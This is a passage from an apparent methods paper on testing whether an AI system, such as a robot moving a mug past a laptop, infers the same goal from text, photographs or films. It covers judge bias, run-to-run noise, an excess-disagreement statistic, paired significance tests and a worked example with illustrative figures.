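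Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to mark answers without a key, and it rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Shared mistakes may be one reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself.

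When a test compares formats, a judge that misreads a film in the same way as the system under test will mark the resulting behaviour as correct. It is safer to withhold the film, give the judge only a record of what the system did and the rival goals in random order, and ask which goal best explains the record. Many robot tasks don't need a judge, because a program can record where the mug went.

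Probes of a model's activations can suggest why two formats led to different behaviour, and patching can test whether an activation affects that behaviour. But researchers have to train a probe on examples labelled with known goals, so its results on new cases are only as reliable as those labels. If the probe indicates the same goal for both formats but the system acts differently, the behaviour is better evidence of whether the inferred goals differ.

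### Disagreement beyond noise

Agents often get different results from the same message. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks varied much more. One agent solved an estimated 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on about 37% of the tasks. The variation remained even when the models were set to always choose the most probable next word.

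A system that disagrees with itself this often will also disagree across formats, even if the format makes no difference. The remedy is to subtract one from the other:

excess disagreement = disagreement between modalities − disagreement within modalities

The first term is the probability that a text run and a video run in the same situation show different goals. The second is the probability that two runs in the same modality show different goals, averaged over text and video. If p_g is the probability that the system infers goal g from the text and q_g is the probability that it infers g from the video, then

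excess disagreement = (1 − Σ p_g q_g) − ½ [(1 − Σ p_g²) + (1 − Σ q_g²)] = ½ Σ (p_g − q_g)²

The result is zero only if the two formats lead to each goal equally often, and 1 if each format always leads to a different goal. Suppose a system infers the intended goal 80% of the time from either format and the same wrong goal otherwise. Two runs will disagree 32% of the time whether they use the same format or different ones, so the excess is zero. With few runs, the estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance.

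The subtraction uses a common statistical idea, comparing variation between groups with variation within them, but it is not an established score for cross-modal agreement. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes a related statistic, the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in an agent's results comes from differences between tasks and how much from repeating the same task. It doesn't compare formats. Krippendorff's alpha can cover more than two formats at once. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (2025) uses it to compare answers to equivalent prompts, but warns that it can be unstable with small samples or when nearly all the answers are the same.

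A system can have zero excess because it picks goals at random or ignores every message. Researchers should therefore report the excess together with how often the system inferred the intended goal and what it did in the controls.

### Paired tests

A paired test can show whether a model does better in one of two formats when it has tried the same tasks in both. The sign test ignores tasks with the same outcome in both formats and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would explain. Liu and colleagues used it for ICLWorld. GPT-6 Astra solved about eight computer tasks only with text and ten only with video, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 81% of the time (p = 0.81). A split of 12 to 2 would give p = 0.013. McNemar's test applies the same idea to a two-by-two table of outcomes, and its exact version gives the same p-value. Beger and colleagues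 used McNemar's test to confirm that models shown images gave the intended rule more often than the correct grid.

Pairing makes a comparison more sensitive because the tasks are equally hard on both sides. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of 164 coding questions. If the analysis ignores which questions each model solved, the difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing the questions lowers this to 8, and also averaging over repeated runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to comparing two formats. Repeated runs don't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so a result that should hold for new tasks also requires testing on enough tasks.

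A paired test of success rates can't establish agreement between formats. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 20 only with text and on another 20 only with video. The test gives p = 1 because the split is even, although the outcomes differ on 40 tasks. To test for excess disagreement, the researcher can shuffle the format labels among the runs of each task, recalculate the excess, and count how often it is at least as large as the excess in the real data. This permutation test is standard in statistics, though its use here is new.

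### The mug experiment

A small experiment with the mug can cover the whole protocol. The robot receives the original instruction, description or photograph, or a set of three films. The instruction and description mention the laptop, while the photograph shows only the mug on the shelf. The films show another desk with the laptop in three different places. A hand moves the mug round the front, round the back and straight across, but never over the laptop.

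The researcher first shows each message to 20 people and asks them to draw the mug's route on new desks. Suppose nearly everyone who received the instruction, the description or the films avoids the laptop, while most of those who saw the photograph draw a straight line across it. The first three formats then match, but the photograph doesn't match them. It is still worth including because a robot that interprets it correctly should behave differently.

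The possible goals are to keep the mug away from the laptop, to take any route, and to follow the front edge. Testing with a large laptop in three different positions distinguishes these goals, assuming that a robot free to take any route chooses the shortest.

| Laptop covers | Never over the laptop | Any route | Front edge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle and front of the desk | Back | Straight | Front |
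| The middle and back of the desk | Front | Straight | Front |
| None of the three routes | Straight | Straight | Front |

Together, the robot's three routes on a desk show which goal it inferred. There are 27 possible combinations of routes, so a robot choosing at random would match one of the three patterns 11% of the time. A robot that always went round the back would match none of them.

The researcher uses 20 desks and runs each format twice, with a new sentence, photograph or set of films for each run on each desk, so the variation within a format includes the effect of wording as well as chance. With 20 desks, three laptop positions, four formats and two runs, this takes 480 trials. In another 60 trials, one for each desk and laptop position, the robot receives no specification. In a final 60, on five of the desks, the researcher uses all four formats to specify that the mug should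 go on the windowsill instead. Before each set of trials, the researcher prompts a separate copy of the robot's model to describe what would count as doing the task correctly.

Suppose the robot leaves the mug alone when it has no specification and takes it to the windowsill when asked. In the main trials, it always gets the mug to the shelf, so the completion rate is 100% in every format. The inferred goals, which are invented to show the arithmetic, are less uniform. Each row covers 40 sets of three routes.

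| Format | Never over the laptop | Any route | Front edge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Description | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Photograph | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Films | 30 | 0 | 10 |

For each desk, the researcher compares each of the two instruction runs with each of the two runs in another format, which gives 80 pairs over the 20 desks. Suppose the two runs within any one format disagree on two of the 20 desks.

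| Compared with the instruction | Disagreement between formats | Disagreement within formats | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Films | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Photograph | 90% | 10% | 80% |

The robot infers the same goal from the description and the instruction, apart from noise. The photograph has the largest excess over noise, but this isn't a fault in the robot, because people read the photograph as the robot does.

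All of the excess for the films comes from four desks where the robot followed the front edge after both sets of films and avoided the laptop after both instructions. On each of these desks, there are six ways to choose which two of the four runs to label "films", and two of the six separate the goals as cleanly as the real labels do. The other 16 desks add nothing to the excess however their runs are labelled. The probability of an excess this large by chance is therefore (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. The three matched formats form three pairs, and multiplying by three to correct for the three comparisons gives p = 0.04.

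This would be modality-specific misgeneralization. People found the films clear enough, and the robot could take the right routes on the same four desks after the instruction. The goal it stated after the films could help to locate the cause. If it stated that the mug must follow the front edge, it probably learned the wrong rule from the films. If it stated that the mug must avoid the laptop, it probably understood the films but fell back on a habit when it moved.

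The experiment could easily miss a weaker effect. If the films had misled the robot on only two desks, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 9, too high to rule out coincidence. Detecting a problem that affects one desk in ten would take more desks, more runs on each desk, or both.
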